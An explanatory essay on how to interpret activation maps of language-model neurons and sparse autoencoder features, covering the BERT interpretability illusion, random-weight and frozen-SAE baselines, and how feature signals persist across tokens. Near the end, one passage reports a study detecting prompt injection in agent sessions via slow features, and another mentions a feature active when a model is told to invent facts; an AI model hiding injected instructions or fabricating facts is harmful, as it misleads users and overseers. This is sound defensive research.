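On Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about what songs mean, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton or Johnny Cash's "King of the Hill". In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940 or Everton's talks about a new stadium in June 2006. In the novels, they described people taking things, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie, out of pockets and bags. Someone who had only the Quora questions would have labeled the neuron "meanings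 of songs" and found no exception among the top examples. The description "contains a proper name" fits every sentence the paper quotes from all three groups, but it also fits a great many sentences that came nowhere near the top ten.

### Patterns in random directions

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences, each set drawn from a single collection. Some sets were the ten sentences that most activated a randomly chosen neuron, some were the top ten for a random direction, and others were ten random sentences. A random direction is an arbitrary mixture of all 768 neurons, and its activation is the dot product of that mixture with the hidden state. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set, knowing the collection but not whether the sentences were top examples or random. A pattern could be a shared topic, wording or structure,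 and it had to cover at least three of the ten sentences.

| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Average number of sentences in a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top examples of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

With so few sets, the true rates for neurons and random directions could differ by about 20 percentage points either way. But anyone who accepts a pattern in the top ten as evidence that a neuron is meaningful would also have to accept most random directions as meaningful.

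The patterns rarely carried over from one collection to another. After merging equivalent descriptions, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. For a check that did not depend on annotators, they divided the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and tested whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within a single collection, between 23% and 30% of the neuron-token pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance, but only 1.9% showed one in all four collections.

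Some neurons carry information that holds across collections. In 1.6% of pairs, the token's frequency rose in all four collections or fell in all four. Based on the single-collection rates, this would happen in about 0.06% of pairs if the trends in the four collections were unrelated. The tokens most often involved are words like "can", "is" and "was", so much of this information may concern grammar, which a reader looking for topics would easily miss.

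### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three sources of the illusion. The first is that each collection occupies its own region of the space of hidden states. A simple classifier could identify which collection a sentence came from using its hidden state, with high accuracy. If the space were a map with the Quora questions in the west and the novels in the east, and a high activation of neuron 221 meant far north, the northernmost questions and the northernmost novel sentences would still be far apart and might have nothing in common.

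This explains why the patterns differ between collections, but not why there are patterns at all. The second source is local coherence, which arises because BERT gives similar sentences similar hidden states. The sentences furthest along a direction within a region will often include close neighbours, and neighbours tend to share a topic whichever direction we choose. To test this, the researchers compared the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped more for directions with a pattern than for those without (0.026 against 0.010, p = 0.0004). Complete overlap would be 1, so I don't think these scores support the paper's stronger claim that the patterns arise primarily from local geometry.

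Unusual sentences add to the effect. A Quora question about a word in Dr. Dre's "Still D.R.E." was among the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. The 1% of Quora questions farthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places. Such questions may partly explain neuron 221's song pattern, since they lie far out in many directions at once. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 10%, so outliers can't fully explain it.

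The third source is the annotators. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another found 40 in 25.

BERT may still have meaningful directions. The paper distinguishes three cases, which we can apply to neuron 221 and songs. If songs were a global concept for this neuron, sentences about songs would become more common as its activation rose in every collection. If they were a dataset-level concept, this would happen only among Quora questions. If they were a local concept, questions about songs would form a cluster, but no direction would lead steadily towards more of them. The top ten Quora questions could look the same in all three cases. The other collections are evidence against a global concept. To tell the remaining two cases apart, we would have to look at Quora questions with middling and low activations.

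*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), a study of neurons that promote one particular next token, offers more varied text as a partial defence against the illusion. Its texts come from The Pile, which combines many smaller datasets, and each neuron's top prompts came from at least two of them. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text. The BERT results suggest that this may be common. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared two collections on the same neuron, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, a top ten from the combined text would have come entirely from one collection. Feature pages would be more helpful if they stated how many sources their examples came from.

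### What twenty examples can support

Ranking examples by activation strength can mislead even within one dataset. Suppose a feature has 10,000 activations, of which the strongest 100 all concern concept A and the other 9,900 concern other things. The top 20 examples would show only A, although A accounts for just 1% of the activations.

A random sample of 20 has the opposite weakness. There is an 82% chance that it would contain no example of A at all, so the reader would not learn what the feature responds to most strongly. But a random sample supports a calculation that a ranking does not. If a share p of the activations are exceptions to a label, the chance that n random activations all fit it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest exception rate that is still compatible with a perfect sample at 95% confidence:

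`p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)`

For 20 activations, p is about 14%, so one activation in seven could still be an exception. For five activations, p is about 45%. It drops to 3% with 100 activations and below 1% with 299.

The formula assumes that every activation was equally likely to be selected, but a ranking excludes the weaker ones. In the example above, all 20 top examples were certain to fit the label "A" even though the true exception rate was 99%. If a page samples at random from bands of activation strength, the formula applies within each band. If such a page shows four excerpts per band and all four in the weakest band fit the label, up to 53% of the activations in that band could still be exceptions.

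The formula also assumes independent draws, so twenty active tokens from one article provide much weaker evidence than one token from each of twenty articles. It applies only to the dataset sampled, so we could learn little about novels from even a perfect random sample of Quora questions.

### Do sparse autoencoder features escape?

SAE features have a clear advantage over BERT neurons because they are inactive on most tokens. A BERT neuron has some activation on every sentence and no natural off point, so its top ten sentences are the extreme end of a continuous range. For a rare SAE feature, such as Llama's "distant" feature with roughly 126 active tokens, someone could read every activation in the searched text and avoid the selection problem there. Features also did far better than neurons in Anthropic's blind ratings, which covered the whole activation range.

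The choice of training dataset also affects which features an SAE learns. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* describes SAEs for a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Other researchers had found a direction in the hidden states of chat models that is closely tied to refusing requests. SAEs trained on The Pile could not rebuild this direction from a few interpretable features. The feature most related to refusal was coarse, and it steered the model less well than the direction itself. Training a new SAE on chat data fixed this. Someone with only an SAE trained on The Pile could have found coherent examples for its refusal feature and had no reason to suspect that a better feature was possible.

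Even a well-chosen feature may not carry over to new text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in Google's Gemma 2 that separate questions a model can answer from those it can't. This is hard because the distinction takes a different form in each domain, so they built several datasets to cover those forms. Probes, simple classifiers trained on the hidden states for this one purpose, outperformed the SAE features.

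The features an SAE learns also depend on chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compares SAEs that differ only in the random numbers used to start training. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, two runs shared only 30% of their features. Smaller SAEs can be far more consistent. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, cite a comparison of SAEs with 3,072 features in which 94% had a close match in the other run. They also describe experiments in which the features that reappeared across runs carried most of the information needed for the model's predictions, while the others mostly responded to rare surface forms. Checking whether a feature reappears in a second run takes a lot of compute, but more examples from the first run cannot show whether the feature depends on the random start.

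### Features of models that have learned nothing

A language model with random weights has learned nothing from text. If an SAE trained on its activations still produces coherent maps, that coherence can't come from the model's training.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test on the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They randomized the weights in several ways and trained SAEs on each version. A language model wrote labels for 100 random features per SAE and was scored on how well it could use the labels to recognize correctly marked tokens. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token occurred.

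Models with random weights may produce coherent examples because a token still starts from the same vector every time and its later hidden states stay recognizable, so the SAE can give that token its own feature. A feature for "harbour" would highlight the word in twenty unrelated passages. The highlights would correctly show that the feature responds to that word, but they would not be evidence that the model had learned anything about harbours. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, while in the random models it tended to be lower and did not grow with depth.

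Defenders of SAEs emphasized this difference. In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, commenters pointed out that labels such as "activates on this token" are the easiest to write and score, so the metric scores trivial features highly. One said a random model would not produce, for example, a feature that tracks a token's position in the text. Another noted that Anthropic had run a similar control in 2023 on its one-layer model. With random weights, many features responded to single tokens such as "span" or "file", and others to seemingly arbitrary subsets of code or LaTeX that the researchers could not interpret. The researchers concluded that training had created a richer structure than the text alone.

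Heap and colleagues largely agree. They say that SAEs may capture much more in trained models, and that their criticism concerns the average scores. They add that the gap in scores was wider in small models than in larger ones, so the 2023 result on a tiny model may be less reassuring than it looks.

Comparing features directly is more informative than comparing their scores. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) finds that the features of trained models are much less similar to those of randomized models than to those of other trained models. If features reflected only the statistics of the text, we would expect trained and randomized models to have much more similar features.

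Chess provides a sharper test because the position on the board is known exactly. In a 2024 study that Shi and colleagues summarize, researchers scored how well SAE features could rebuild the board from a model trained on lists of moves. The best score was 0.85 for the trained model and 0.01 for a random one. Heap and colleagues object that useful chess concepts may not be sparse in the way language concepts are, so the result may not transfer. Surface regularities can also raise the score. In the chess study, an early layer with little information about the board scored 0.52, mostly because many pieces are still on their starting squares. When the researchers left those squares out, the score fell to 0.01.

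### Random directions inside the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (posted February 2026, revised November), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained language model but made parts of the SAE random. They began with synthetic data built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, added a few at a time to make artificial hidden states, and trained SAEs with 3,200 features on those states. A true direction counted as recovered if an SAE feature pointed within about 37 degrees of it (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8).

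Three of the four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true directions. According to Shi and colleagues, nearly all the recovered directions belonged to the most frequent features. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all features were equally frequent. How many directions an SAE recovers therefore depends on the method and the data. The synthetic features were independent of one another, unlike concepts in real text, though Korznikov and colleagues expect realistic data to be even harder.

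An SAE can reconstruct data well from the wrong features because a direction between two true features captures part of both. Suppose the directions for "ports" and "weddings" are at right angles and an SAE feature points halfway between them. The feature accounts for half the variance along each direction but recovers neither, since it is 45 degrees from both. If the port texts in the dataset activate it more strongly, the same selection effect will fill the top 20 examples with ports, and the map will look coherent.

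The researchers trained three restricted SAEs and a normal one on real hidden states. The figures below are for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and use BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the strongest activations across a batch of tokens.

| Version | Restriction | Weights that determine the highlights | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | none | trained | 0.852 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | each feature's direction stays within about 37 degrees of its random start | trained | 0.785 |
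| Frozen decoder | the directions stay at their random values | trained | 0.570 |
| Frozen encoder | the encoder weights stay at their random values | random | 0.475 |

To score a feature's interpretability, a language model wrote a label from up to 15 of the feature's top examples, then tried to use the label to separate 50 texts that activated the feature, at varying strengths, from 50 that didn't. In the main result, the baselines scored 0.87 and fully trained SAEs scored 0.90, where guessing would score 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues also read the best-scoring features of the restricted SAEs and found some that seemed abstract, such as words expressing kindness or phrases for future deadlines.

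I think the headline overstates the problem for activation maps, because the highlights depend only on the encoder, which is still trained in both versions with a restricted decoder. The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88, but its highlights came from trained weights. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that encoder weights also move little in training, but this baseline does not hold them in place. The frozen encoder is closer to Bolukbasi's random directions, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. A researcher browsing for interesting features would still find many plausible labels for random weights, but a random encoder does not match a trained one. In BERT, 82% of random directions had a pattern in their top ten. The lower figure here may partly reflect a harder test, since the score includes weaker activations, but the two studies differ in too many other ways for a direct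 comparison.

The near-equal scores undermine the step from a coherent map to a claim about the feature's direction. With a soft-frozen decoder, the chance that any of the 73,728 directions can reach a particular target is below 10⁻³¹⁵ by the paper's calculation, yet the maps are nearly as easy to label. Someone who plans to steer with a feature because its highlights look right is relying on its decoder direction, which the highlights do not test.

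Tests of the direction itself give mixed results. In a task that swaps one fact about a city for another, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.73 at layer 12 and the trained one scored 0.72. At the other sites, all versions scored close to 0.5, so the task did not distinguish them. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an SAE with a frozen decoder was markedly worse than trained SAEs at controlling how GPT-2 works out which of two people a sentence refers to. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a criticism of current evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone who proposes a new SAE train the three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each measure.

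Some of the randomness may also come from stopping training too early. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Bright Liu trained SAEs on a small model for arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction error leveled off by epoch 20, when directions from separate runs were no more similar than random ones. Their similarity kept rising for over 1,000 epochs and ended at 2.44 times the random level. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports the same early pattern when computing power is limited, with similarity within 1.5% of the random level even though the reconstruction appears to have converged. Researchers who end training when the error stops falling may be labeling features whose directions have hardly begun to settle.

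## How a feature's signal fades after the word that activates it

In the ferry sentence, the port feature has an activation of 4.8 at "harbour" and 1.2 at "at", and is inactive at "dawn". The word "at" has nothing to do with ports, and its activation could be left over from "harbour". Someone who finds many weak activations like this after strong ones on a feature page may instead conclude that the feature also responds to prepositions, or may dismiss them as noise.

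### Why the signal carries over and why it weakens

Attention can copy information about the harbour into later hidden states, where it helps the model predict what follows "at". If the copied information points along the feature's direction, the feature's sum may stay above its threshold, which gives the later word some colour.

The signal usually weakens because a hidden state has limited room, and at each later token the model needs some of that room to predict a new next word. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, show this in a five-layer transformer they trained on artificial sentences of 32 tokens. A program generated each sentence from a tree, in which one hidden symbol expands into two, each of those into two more, and so on down to the tokens. Because the researchers knew the whole tree, they could calculate how much of the variation in a hidden state encoded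 each symbol.

In layer 3, the symbol that generates tokens 1 to 4 accounts for 99% of the variation at token 4, where its span ends. Its share falls to 70% at token 5, 36% at token 6, 16% at token 7 and less than 1% at token 8, where the symbol that generates tokens 1 to 8 accounts for about 83%. The broader symbol summarizes everything about the first eight tokens that matters for later ones, so the model no longer needs the narrower one. In the final layer, which prepares the output, most of the older symbols are gone. At token 31, the current token accounts for 7% of the variation and the prediction of the next one for 31%.

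These results come from a single training run, and natural text has no such tidy tree. But they suggest that a signal can either fade over several tokens or drop sharply when a stretch of text is complete.

Models before transformers also kept less about distant words. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) studies LSTMs, which process text one token at a time and carry a summary forward. It reports that shuffling the words more than 50 tokens back did not affect the model's performance, although it still mattered which words they were.

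### A measure of persistence

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how long the signal of ordinary SAE features lasts. They define the signal of feature j at token t as the projection of the hidden state onto the feature's direction, scaled to length 1:

`p_j(t) = d_j · x(t)`

They then compare the signal at the moment of activation with the signal τ tokens later, where τ is the lag:

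`R_j(τ) = ( E[p_j(t+τ) | f_j(t) > 0] − E[p_j(t)] ) / ( E[p_j(t) | f_j(t) > 0] − E[p_j(t)] )`

E stands for an average, and the condition f_j(t) > 0 restricts it to tokens t where the feature is active. The baseline, E[p_j(t)], is the feature's average signal over all tokens. An R of 1 means that the whole increase over the baseline remains, and an R of 0 means that the signal has returned to the baseline. Suppose the baseline is 1, and the signal averages 6 where the feature is active and 3 ten tokens later. Then R(10) is (3 − 1)/(6 − 1), or 0.4. If we didn't subtract the baseline, we would get 3/6, or 0.5, and a feature whose direction is slightly present everywhere would seem to persist forever.

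Luo and colleagues trained two kinds of SAE for each of two models, using layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each SAE has 16,384 features, about 20 of which are active at each token. The team measured R at lags from 1 to 512 in documents from The Pile. A feature had to be active at least 256 times, and at least 64 of those activations had to be followed by enough text to measure R at every lag, so the results exclude rare features.

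The control texts joined intact sentences from different documents, so the topic changed from one sentence to the next. In both the natural and the shuffled texts, the median R was high at lag 1 and then fell. In the natural documents it was still clearly above zero at lag 512, while in the shuffled texts it reached roughly zero well before that.

Luo and colleagues fit a power law to the decay, in which R is proportional to τ^(−β). The exponent β was about 0.32 for natural documents and between 0.87 and 0.92 for shuffled ones. Each doubling of the distance therefore removes about 20% of the remaining signal in a natural document and 45–47% in a shuffled one. At lag 512, nine doublings from lag 1, about 14% of the lag-1 signal remains in a natural document and less than 0.5% in a shuffled one. These percentages come from the fitted curves and may be off at any particular lag.

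Features vary a lot around these medians. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the SAE fixed and added a weighted copy of its earlier activations to its reconstruction of each hidden state, with one weight per feature. If the port feature's activation at "harbour" helps reconstruct the hidden state at the next token, its weight should be positive. At lag 1, 76% to 91% of the weights were positive, depending on the model and SAE. For the remaining features, an earlier activation did not predict more of the same signal.

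The gains in reconstruction were small. For one type of SAE (BatchTopK), the correction removed 0.89% of the error on Pythia at lag 1 and 0.22% at lag 32. On Gemma it removed about 0.40% at lag 1 and 0.02% at lag 16. Earlier activations from shuffled text gave no improvement. Small gains are expected because the SAE already receives whatever attention has carried into the current hidden state. The correction can only recover what the SAE missed, such as a signal too weak to pass its cut-off.

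### The signal and the colour

R uses the decoder direction d_j, but the colour depends on the encoder weights, the bias and usually a cut-off, so R does not measure how long the colour lasts after a word. In a simplified, invented example, the encoder and the decoder direction give the same number for the signal. "Harbour" produces a signal of 5, each later token keeps 0.8 of the previous token's signal, and the map colours only tokens with a signal above 1.

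| Tokens after "harbour" | Signal | Share remaining | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 100% | yes |
| 1 | 4.00 | 80% | yes |
| 4 | 2.05 | 41% | yes |
| 7 | 1.05 | 21% | yes |
| 8 | 0.84 | 17% | no |
| 12 | 0.34 | 7% | no |

The word at lag 8 is not highlighted, although 17% of the signal remains. The signal fell by only 0.21 between lags 7 and 8, so the end of the highlight doesn't correspond to any special event in the model.

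The coloured tail is also longer when the signal starts stronger. With the same decay and cut-off, a signal that starts at 20 would stay coloured up to lag 13, and one that starts at 2.5 only up to lag 4. Top examples will therefore tend to have longer tails than a feature's ordinary activations, even if the signal fades at the same rate in both.

The tail looks different depending on how the SAE applies its cut-off. A JumpReLU SAE leaves values above the cut-off unchanged, so the last coloured word would have an activation of 1.05. If a plain ReLU SAE creates the cut-off with a bias of −1, every value drops by 1 and that word would have an activation of 0.05. The JumpReLU map ends with a faint but possibly visible tint, while the ReLU map fades smoothly into white.

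Real encoders and decoders also give different measures of the signal. If the directions of the ship and port features overlap, a later mention of a ship raises the port feature's projection, and therefore R, even if the port feature is inactive there. The reverse can also happen. As Cagnetta and Acevedo point out, a model need not write the same information along the same direction at every position. Information about the harbour could therefore last much longer than R indicates, in a form that this feature doesn't detect.

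Cagnetta and Acevedo measured the length of highlights by counting the consecutive tokens on which a feature is active. They studied the 1,000 most active features in each layer of five models, using SAEs that other groups had released. In Gemma 2 2B, the average run grew from 1.1 tokens at layer 0 to 1.8 in deeper layers. Chance alone produces some runs longer than one token, since a feature that is active at random on a fraction f of tokens has runs of average length 1/(1 − f), or 1.05 when f is 5%. But when they shuffled the tokens within each text, the average stayed between 1.1 and 1.3 at every layer, so chance doesn't explain the growth with depth.

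Most highlights are therefore only one or two tokens long. Some features' highlights average tens of tokens, but in every layer fewer than 1% of features average more than 25. Yet Luo and colleagues could still measure a signal in the same model 512 tokens after the activating word. The two studies used different SAEs, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain.

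Some of the short runs are pieces of a longer run with a gap in it. A weakly active feature can drop below the cut-off for one token, or lose its place among the k strongest features, and then return. For a typical feature, 5% to 11% of runs were followed by exactly one inactive token and then another run. Joining these runs raised the average run length by 10% to 44%, depending on the layer. A single white word within a coloured phrase is therefore weak evidence that the feature has stopped representing something.

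Cagnetta and Acevedo also provide some evidence about the unhighlighted words just after a highlight. They took long runs of persistent features and measured how similar the hidden states in the run were to the hidden state at a later reference token. They then removed the feature's direction from the earlier hidden states and measured again. A large drop in similarity means that the reference token's hidden state still contains much of the feature's signal. The table shows the change in similarity on text from The Pile.

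| Model | Reference: last highlighted token | One token later | Three tokens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −3.9% | −0.4% | +0.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | −3.2% | −1.2% | −1.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | −4.4% | −2.1% | −1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | −6.8% | −4.2% | −3.5% |
| Pythia-160M | −12.2% | −8.4% | −7.0% |

About two-thirds of the effect remains on the first unhighlighted word in Pythia-160M, compared with about a tenth in Gemma 2 2B. A gradually fading signal would need to drop only a little to lose its highlight, as in the invented case. The sharp fall in Gemma 2 2B looks more like the artificial sentences, where the model dropped a symbol once its span was complete. But the table covers only the 500 longest runs in one deep layer of each model, so it may not apply to the one-word highlights that make up most maps.

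### A sparse autoencoder with memory

An ordinary SAE has no way to represent that the port feature was active three words ago. Luo and colleagues designed the Persistent SAE to add this. It first computes an activation a_j(t) from the current hidden state, as usual, and then updates a running state:

`h_j(t) = λ_j · h_j(t−1) + (1 − λ_j) · a_j(t)`

The decoder rebuilds the hidden state from h instead of a. Training sets a persistence coefficient λ_j between 0 and 0.999 for each feature, and raises it if carrying the feature forward helps rebuild later hidden states.

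Suppose two features each have an activation of 5 at one token and 0 afterwards. With λ = 0.1, the first feature's state is 4.5 at that token, 0.45 at the next and 0.045 at the one after. With λ = 0.8, the second feature's state is 1, then 0.8, then 0.64. The second feature responds less to a single word, but its signal fades more slowly. If both features had an activation of 5 at every token, both states would approach 5. A high λ therefore suits information that many words in a passage support, such as its topic.

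Two other designs model time. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026) assigns some features in advance to slowly changing content. *Priors in Time* (2025) splits each hidden state into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new.

Most features in the Persistent SAEs faded quickly. For Pythia-160M, the median λ was about 0.13, so a typical feature lost 87% of its state after one token, and 95% of features had a λ below about 0.45. Different starting values for λ hardly changed the results. Larger models tended to have more persistent features, with a median λ of 0.34 in Pythia-12B. Features with a higher λ also kept more of their signal by a separate measure, R, so the coefficients seem to capture a real difference between features.

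Luo and colleagues call the half of features with the lowest λ "fast" and the 1% with the highest λ "slow". One fast feature in Gemma 2 2B responds to the phrase "all of". A slow one, with a λ of 0.918, is labeled "terms related to cosmology and advanced scientific concepts".

The researchers sorted all features into five groups by λ and compared the words that activated each group with how common those words are overall. Faster features activated disproportionately on nouns, and slower ones on punctuation and conjunctions. On a map, a slow feature may therefore highlight a comma or an "and", which reveals little about the topic. The model may gather information about the preceding clause at these positions, as other studies of punctuation have suggested. A feature's activations can also be scattered across a passage, so its highlights need not be next to the words that best express its topic.

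The difference affects automatic labels. The scores below measure how well GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI language model, predicted activations in new text using labels it had written from top examples.

| Features | Score, Pythia-160M | Score, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Fast features of the Persistent SAE | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Slow features of the Persistent SAE | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| All features of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE | 0.91 | 0.87 |

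The lower scores don't necessarily mean slow features represent less. Someone with the correct label "cosmology" still has to guess which commas in an article about cosmology will activate the feature. The test also used only the activation a at each token, not the state h, which holds what the feature has accumulated.

Activations and states can differ greatly in how clearly they separate subjects. Luo and colleagues joined text on four subjects into one sequence and compared the slow features at every pair of tokens. Measured by activations, the average similarity was 0.17 for two tokens from the same subject and 0.14 for two from different subjects. Measured by states, the gap between the two averages was 0.57. The states are running averages, which makes neighbouring tokens similar by construction, and the result comes from a single sequence. But an ordinary map shows only the activations,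 so it would not have shown most of the difference between subjects.

Readers may not need a new SAE to get some of this benefit. As a baseline, the researchers applied a running average with λ = 0.9 to the features of an ordinary SAE on Gemma 2 2B. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the current subject, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With all features, the running average raised the score from 0.79 to 0.91, above the Persistent SAE's 0.83. The Persistent SAE has the advantage of concentrating the information in fewer features, since the classifier scored 0.80 using only its slowest 1%. A feature page could offer a running average as a second way to colour the text.

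In a final test, Luo and colleagues looked for signs of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI agent reads. They replayed recorded agent sessions through Gemma 2 2B and trained a classifier at the end of the suspicious passage. They then applied it, without retraining, at points up to 350 tokens later. The fast features and the ordinary SAEs gave the strongest signal at the start, but their accuracy fell towards chance with distance. The slow features kept a clearer signal.

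Memory alone can't explain much of this result. At λ = 0.918, the highest value among the paper's examples, a feature loses half its state after about eight tokens and keeps less than 2% after 50. Only a feature with λ close to the limit of 0.999 would keep a large share, about 70%, over 350 tokens. For most slow features, the signal must come from new activations. Luo and colleagues suggest that both sources contribute, and that new activations may reflect information the model has carried forward from the injection.

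### What an average decay can hide

R averages over every place where a feature was active, and the average may not describe any of them. If R is 0.5 at lag 20, every passage could have kept half of the signal, or half of the passages could have kept all of it and the rest none. In the first case, most maps would show a paler word 20 tokens later. In the second, they would show either full colour or white.

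R can decline smoothly even when the signal ends abruptly in every passage. Suppose a port topic is equally likely to last 2, 10, 50 or 250 tokens, and the signal stays at full strength until the topic ends. R would then fall from 1 to 0.75 after 2 tokens, 0.5 after 10, 0.25 after 50 and 0 after 250. With more topic lengths, these steps would blend into a gradual decline. Plotting the passages individually would show the abrupt endings.

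Repeated mentions are a more serious problem, because the formula for R counts every later token, including those where the feature becomes active again. If "harbour" appears about every 30 words in articles about ports, R will be high around lag 30 even if attention carries no information that far. The shuffled control can't distinguish repeated mentions from context that a model might carry forward, because moving to another document removes both.

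The topic of a document may also raise the signal throughout. Cagnetta and Acevedo found a similar effect in whole hidden states in Gemma 2 9B. In its deeper layers, hidden states hundreds of tokens apart stayed somewhat similar, which could look like very slow fading. When they subtracted each text's average hidden state, this long, flat tail disappeared. The tail therefore came from something all tokens in the text shared, and it is little evidence of how long any single word's influence lasts. The long tail of R in natural documents could well have the same cause.

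Researchers could easily check this by computing R at negative lags, for the words before the feature became active. These models can't pass information backwards, so "harbour" cannot have raised the signal on earlier words. If R is as high 100 tokens before the word as 100 tokens after it, the word probably isn't responsible for the signal in either place.

A better test would insert the word and compare two versions of the same passage, one with "The ferry left the old harbour" and one with "The ferry left the old theatre". The passage would not mention ports again. Because the rest of the text is the same, any difference in the feature's activation at a later token must come from the changed word. Repeating this over many passages would show how the activation and its visible colour change with distance from the word.

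No published study appears to have measured how an SAE feature's activation fades after the word that triggers it. In one of the closest studies, *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) trained classifiers to read emotions from hidden states and could still detect the initial emotional tone hundreds of tokens later. But a classifier can combine information from many directions, so this doesn't show how long any one feature stays active. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) counts how many tokens come before the word that should activate a feature. This shows whether the feature needs some preceding text, but not how long it stays active afterwards.

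## Topic and tone features that activate at scattered words

A feature's label can describe the topic or tone of a whole passage even though the feature is active at only a few of the words. Suppose a feature labeled "shipping" is active at "crews", a comma and "grain" in a news report about a port. The whole report is about shipping, and nothing obvious sets those three tokens apart from their neighbours. In a 2024 online discussion, one critic complained that many Claude 3 Sonnet features look like this. The texts in the top examples clearly share a property, but the highlighted positions within each text seem arbitrary, and the label doesn't describe them.

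Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, also report that features for concepts commonly activate at scattered positions. They trained SAEs on the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and had Claude label the features. One label was "Punctuation tokens within flowery, poetic, literary prose passages". Another feature was active on prepositions and conjunctions in made-up factual accounts. Its average activation was 42 times higher when a system prompt told the model to invent facts than when it told the model to state only what it was certain of. The feature reflects a property of the whole answer, although the highlighted words carry little meaning themselves.

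A topic or tone feature may activate at scattered words for two main reasons. The signal may be present throughout the passage but the SAE drops it at most words, or the model may keep the information at particular words.

### How a sparsity penalty breaks up a continuous signal

An SAE encodes each token separately and pays a sparsity cost every time a feature is active. To see the effect, take a single feature whose direction has length 1, and let s be the strength of the hidden state's signal along that direction. The best activation a is the one that minimizes

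`(s − a)² + λa`

where a can't be negative. These are the reconstruction error and sparsity penalty from SAE training, reduced to one feature. Setting the derivative, −2(s − a) + λ, to zero gives a = s − λ/2. If that is below zero, the best choice is zero, so

`a = max(0, s − λ/2)`

This is the encoder formula with a bias of −λ/2. The table applies it to four words from the port report, with invented signals.

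| Word | Signal | Activation with λ = 2 | Activation with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| crews | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| unload | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| grain | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| overnight | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |

All four words have a shipping signal, but with λ = 2 the map highlights only "crews" and "grain". The activation at "crews" is twice that at "grain", although the signal is only 17% stronger. Activating the feature at "grain" only slightly reduces the SAE's total of error and penalty, from 1.44 to 1.40.

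A feature that is active throughout a 200-token passage incurs the penalty 200 times, but it also improves the reconstruction 200 times, so the penalty doesn't discourage features just for covering long passages. With a signal of 3 at every token, the feature's activation would be 2 throughout and the map would be solid orange. The map flickers only if the signal is close to the threshold. Such a signal is plausible for topics because, as Der and colleagues point out, much of a hidden state has to encode the token's place in the text and what comes next.

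An SAE that keeps a fixed number of features per token can make a topic feature flicker on and off even if the topic signal is constant. Suppose an SAE keeps the two strongest features at each token, and a shipping feature reaches 1.2 at every token. At "unload", two features for the word itself reach 2.0 and 1.5, so the shipping feature is dropped. At the next comma, only one other feature exceeds 1.2, so the shipping feature stays. If punctuation and short function words have fewer strong features of their own, topic features would tend to survive there. BatchTopK reduces this competition by applying the limit across many tokens together, so a token with many strong features can keep more than the average number. A gap can also appear where a more specific feature activates instead of the broader one.

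Both accounts assume that the signal persists at the unhighlighted words. Luo and colleagues found that a feature's signal outlasts its activation on average, which gives this assumption some support.

### What an ordinary SAE assumes about neighbouring words

*Priors in Time* makes a more general argument. Training an SAE can be understood as a search for the most probable activations given the hidden states. The sparsity penalty then acts as a prior, an assumption about which activations are likely before the SAE has seen any data. Because the total penalty is a sum over tokens, the prior is a product:

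`P(z_1, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z_1)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))`

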